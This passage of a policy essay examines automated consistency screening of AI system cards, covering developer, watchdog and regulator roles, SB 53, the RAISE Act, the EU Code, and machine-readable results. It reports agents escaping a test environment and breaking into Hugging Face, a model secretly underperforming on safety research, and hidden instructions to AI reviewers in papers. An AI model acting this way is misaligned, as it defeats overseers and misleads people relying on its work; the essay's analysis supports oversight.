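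Planting errors would still leave the number of natural errors unknown. To estimate it, two people could each read a few of the cards in full without seeing the pipeline's output or each other's notes. If one found 12 errors and the other 10, with 6 in common, the estimated total for those cards would be 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. This assumes that the two readers find errors independently, but both will notice the obvious ones, so the true number is probably higher.

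## Who would run the screen, and how developers could respond

A developer, an outside group and a regulator could all run the same software on the same system card and get much the same flags. The three cases would differ in who pays to check whether the flags are real errors, who sees the false alarms, and what happens once someone confirms an error.

| | Developer, before release | Outside group, after release | Regulator or auditor, on filing |
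|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for adjudication | The developer | Donors, a university or volunteers | Taxpayers, or developers through fees |
| Who sees the flags | The company's staff | The group, then the developer, the public or both | The regulator or auditor, then the developer |
| What follows from a confirmed error | Staff correct it before anyone else reads the card | A public correction, if the developer agrees | A demand for a correction, or a penalty if the error breaks a law |
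| Access to the data behind the card | Full | None | Depends on the law or contract |

The developer can check a card most cheaply, because its staff can settle many flags by opening the original test records. Checking a long card for 30 hours at $50 an hour would cost $1,500. But outsiders cannot tell whether the check took place or what the staff did with the flags. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, think third parties are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how that has worked in other industries. A developer could partly address this distrust by publishing the checker's name, the number of flags and the number of errors it corrected.

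An outside group can apply one method to every developer's cards, but many of its flags will stay unresolved unless the developer responds. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, had accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's safety framework requires safeguards against behavior such as deception and sabotage of safety research in models with high cybersecurity risk. The model had reached that risk level, and the Midas Project saw no sign of the safeguards. Outsiders could compare the framework with the safety report published with the model, but they needed OpenAI to explain what it had meant. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, conceded that the wording was "ambiguous," and said it had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report.

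A regulator can demand an answer, and the law can require developers to pay for the work. New York, for example, will charge large developers a share of the cost of running its new AI office. Auditors usually depend on a contract with the company they audit, which gives them a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose financial ties, observe cooling-off periods when moving between auditing and working for developers, and work under standard terms, so that companies cannot seek out a lenient one. They also propose a separate body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

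Access can still be narrow. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. An auditor working under these terms might confirm an error in a system card but be unable to publish the proof.

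Screening by an outside group can also test a developer's own screening. If a developer screens its cards carefully before release, an outside group that runs a similar screen afterwards should confirm few obvious errors. If the group confirms many, the developer's check was poor or never happened.

### Public posting or private notice

An outside group that runs the screen has to decide whether to publish its flags immediately or write to the developer first. Researchers disagreed about the same choice in the 2016 PubPeer dispute over statcheck.

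One reason to post flags immediately is that most people probably read a card soon after its release. A company that learns of an error privately can also correct it without telling readers. Zhu found nine cases in which developers replaced the file of a safety framework with changed text under the same web address or version label, without a new identifier. A public flag leaves a record and lets other readers help check whether the error is real. False alarms about system cards also do less harm than those on PubPeer did, because a large company can defend itself more easily than a single psychologist.

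Telling the developer privately before posting a flag would make the published flags more accurate, because a developer can often settle a false alarm in minutes by pointing to a footnote or a rounding rule. If the group posts first, a headline about a contradictory risk rating may reach far more people than the later explanation. A few such mistakes would also give developers a good reason to ignore the group's correct flags. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audits give companies a structured chance to correct factual errors, without letting the companies influence the conclusions.

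Private notice with a short, fixed deadline keeps most of the advantages of both:

1. The group saves a dated copy of the card, and a person checks each flag before anyone outside the group sees it.
2. The group sends the developer the remaining flags, with both passages quoted and page numbers.
3. The developer has perhaps five working days to reply, or two for flags about risk ratings and thresholds.
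4. The group then publishes the flags, the replies and its own verdicts, whether or not the developer has corrected the card.
5. It also publishes the number of flags that turned out to be wrong, so that readers can judge its precision.

Security researchers use similar deadlines for software flaws but often allow months, because attackers could exploit a flaw before the company fixes it. A wrong number in a system card rarely creates that risk, so the deadline can be much shorter.

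### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 prohibits some false or misleading statements in system cards. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, and a system card can serve as that report. The developer must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue) also must not make such a statement about its compliance with its own safety framework. The ban does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

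According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the full act, large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or evading control.

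An inconsistency alone would therefore rarely break the law. For example, reporting two different scores for the same coding test does not concern catastrophic risk. The Mythos Preview card reports twenty sandbagging transcripts, but its counts add up to 21. This discrepancy is more relevant to catastrophic risk because the transcripts come from tests for dangerous abilities, but it changes no conclusion and is hardly material.

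The two ratings of alignment risk in the Fable 5 card are the best candidate. They concern the danger of a model acting against its developer's wishes, which overlaps with the act's definition, and Anthropic treats "low" and "very low" as different levels. However, the wrong rating in the summary made the model look more dangerous than the body of the card did, and Anthropic corrected it, so the good-faith exception would probably apply.

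The exception could be harder to use if a developer had received a detailed notice of a contradiction and then repeated the false statement in its next card, because the developer could not easily call that reasonable. A confirmed flag may be most useful to a prosecutor as evidence of what the developer knew and when.

Prosecutors can also use other laws, because the duties in SB 53 add to existing ones. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), a press release from November, the California Attorney General's Office announced a lawsuit against OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents. The office alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. According to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026), the state also accuses OpenAI of making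 deceptive safety claims. Testing these allegations requires comparing the company's statements with its conduct, which a program that reads only the statements cannot do.

In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, Scott Singer and colleagues describe the approach behind SB 53, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify their claims. The report advises California to strengthen its capacity for evaluating models. A consistency screen could help officials choose which passages to ask about, but it could not replace their questioning.

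### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) bans the same false and misleading statements as California's law and has the same good-faith exception, so an inconsistency alone would matter just as rarely. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and private citizens cannot sue under the act.

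The act also sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for false information that a developer fails to correct, but the penalty applies to a separate registration statement listing the company's owners, addresses and contacts, not to the system card.

New York is better placed than California to run a routine screen. Its new office, within the Department of Financial Services, will be funded by fees from developers. The office can also adopt rules and consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could use these powers to ask for corrections or for results in a standard format, though the act doesn't require it to do either.

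### Model Reports in the European Union

Developers that sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) promise to give the EU's AI Office a Model Report, separate from the system card, by the time they release a model that could pose systemic risks. In it, they must justify why the risks are acceptable and include all test results relevant to understanding them. They must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. With enough samples, officials could recompute some scores and catch errors that are invisible in a public card. The AI Office sees the report without redactions, except those that national security laws require, but the developer does not have to publish it.

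A signatory must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case for accepting the risks. One of the Code's examples is a development suggesting that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate. Two conflicting results could meet this standard if the developer's decision depended on which was right, but a wrong caption normally would not. The updated report needs a version number, a date and a list of changes, and the AI Office must receive it within five business days.

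The Code is voluntary, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU AI Act. The Commission's enforcement powers under the act were due to start on August 2, 2026. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

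One ground for a fine is intentionally or negligently supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". Unlike the American laws, this wording does not require the error to be material, so a careless contradiction could in principle qualify. But the clause concerns the Commission's formal requests for information, so it applies most clearly to a wrong answer to such a request, and less clearly to a mistake in a public system card.

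### Cleaner cards without better evidence

If screening became routine, developers would run the same checker before release and remove whatever it flagged. This could make a card look more reliable without improving the tests behind it. Suppose a card gives a refusal rate of 94% in the text and 91% in a table. A careful employee would look up the right number, but one in a hurry could copy either figure over the other, delete one, or write "over 90%" in the text. The checker would pass all four versions, and readers would no longer see the mismatch that signaled an error.

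The incentive also discourages disclosure, because a card that reports each score only once, or reports no scores, has less room for contradictions. Authors could evade statcheck in a similar way, by changing a result's format. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise" and want protection against companies gaming the criteria.

A document alone is not enough to detect deliberate manipulation. In one experiment, Goyal and colleagues trained programs to tell whether the developer of a small classifier had reported the classifier's real response to a query or its response to a different input. The programs' success depended on access to the classifier's internal workings, which a checker that reads only a PDF does not have.

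Even so, correcting a card is worthwhile, because customers, journalists and officials use its figures, and a wrong risk rating misinforms them whether or not the error was deliberate. Most inconsistencies are probably accidents, and a flag gives the developer a reason to look up the right value. The objection is strongest against treating a clean result as a seal of approval. Readers would be less likely to mistake the result for a verdict on the model's safety if it listed what the checker compared and what it could not read.

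A full list of corrections made after release, with the old value, the new value and the reason for each, would make cosmetic fixes easier to detect. Zhu argues for a similar duty for safety frameworks. SB 53 requires developers to justify a material change to a framework but not to list each commitment they changed, so readers can't rely on the justification to learn everything that is different. For system cards, the list would show whether a developer had replaced a number with a better one or only with vaguer wording.

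The other is a count of checkable statements. If a developer's confirmed errors fall from 10 to 5 while its checkable statements fall from 1,000 to 500, the error rate is still 1%, and the new card has fewer errors only because it contains fewer checkable statements.

### Can the checker be trusted?

The best models for this work come from the companies whose cards need checking. A Claude model might be lenient with Anthropic's card, or harsh with OpenAI's. Claude Opus 4.6 found the mistake in the "Dishonesty rate" chart, but this is only weak evidence against such a bias, because the mistake made Anthropic's new model look worse than it was and correcting it helped the company.

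Researchers could measure the bias directly by planting equal numbers of flattering and unflattering mistakes in cards from several developers. If a model found 80% of both kinds in other companies' cards, but only 60% of the flattering ones in its own maker's, it would be favouring its maker. Researchers could also replace the company and model names, as VeriSpec's developers did to avoid refusals, and see whether the flags change. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, so a screen should always include planted errors, not only during a pilot.

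Hidden text is another risk. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that 17 research papers on arXiv contained instructions to AI reviewers, for example to give only positive reviews. The authors had hidden them from human readers with white text or tiny print. A system card could contain similar instructions, although nobody appears to have reported a case. To detect hidden text, a program can compare the text it extracts from the file with the text visible in an image of each page, and a person can look at any difference. Cards may also quote such instructions openly, because developers test whether their models obey them. The checker therefore has to examine any instructions in the card without following them.

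Using models from several developers makes the screen less dependent on any one company. It also catches more of the errors, but gives people more flags to check. Any of the models could raise flags, but a model from a company other than the card's publisher would do the second pass, which removes apparent false alarms. Otherwise, the publisher's own model could remove valid flags before a person saw them.

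Models from different companies can still overlook the same errors, such as the deletions that every system in Litvak's test missed. If the screen included a model with downloadable weights, anyone could later rerun exactly the same version. Arithmetic checks in ordinary code aren't biased toward any developer, which is one reason to move as much of the screen as possible into code.

### Machine-readable results

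Developers could make that easier by publishing a data file with each card. The file would list every result with the exact model version, test, settings, sample size, unit and score, much as the Every Eval Ever format already does. If a record listed 400 tasks, 320 of them solved, a program could apply simple rules:

- The score must equal 320 / 400, or 80.0%.
- Any printed confidence interval must match the one calculated from these two counts.
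- The tasks in all subcategories must add up to 400, unless the record says that they overlap.
- If the score is above a stated risk threshold, the record must say so or explain why the threshold does not apply.

The program would not have to read charts, guess which numbers belong together or recover tables from a PDF. Most of the false alarms from file conversion and mismatched settings would disappear. Developers could also generate the card's tables and charts from the file, so that they would always match.

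Company accounts offer a precedent. In 2009, the US Securities and Exchange Commission began requiring companies to label the figures in their financial statements in a format called XBRL, which lets software test whether the figures add up. Du, Vasarhelyi and Zheng found thousands of errors in the early filings (*XBRL Mandate*, 2013), but the number per filing fell as companies gained experience. The labelling itself also caused mistakes, such as wrong signs and labels. The fall is encouraging, though it came from practice as well as from checking. Accounting also has the advantage of detailed standards that define terms such as revenue, while no comparable standard defines a jailbreak test.

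A shared format would need constant updates as developers change their tests, and it could discourage new tests that do not fit it. Preparing the file would take staff time just before release, when staff are busiest. SB 53 and the RAISE Act let developers redact trade secrets and security details, so the format would also need a way to mark a value as withheld.

A data file would also make one kind of error harder to notice. When employees copy numbers by hand, a mistake usually makes two passages contradict each other. But if a wrong number enters the data file, every table, chart and summary will repeat it, so a consistency check will miss the error. Random samples of the underlying answers, like those the EU Code requires, would give an auditor some chance of catching it.

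Claims in words would still need a reader. Storing a risk rating in a fixed field of a file would have exposed the conflict in the Fable 5 card, but a file cannot show whether "on par with" is a fair summary of two scores. A requirement could begin with the tests used to decide whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, because they are a small part of a long card and a wrong number there can affect which safeguards the developer applies.
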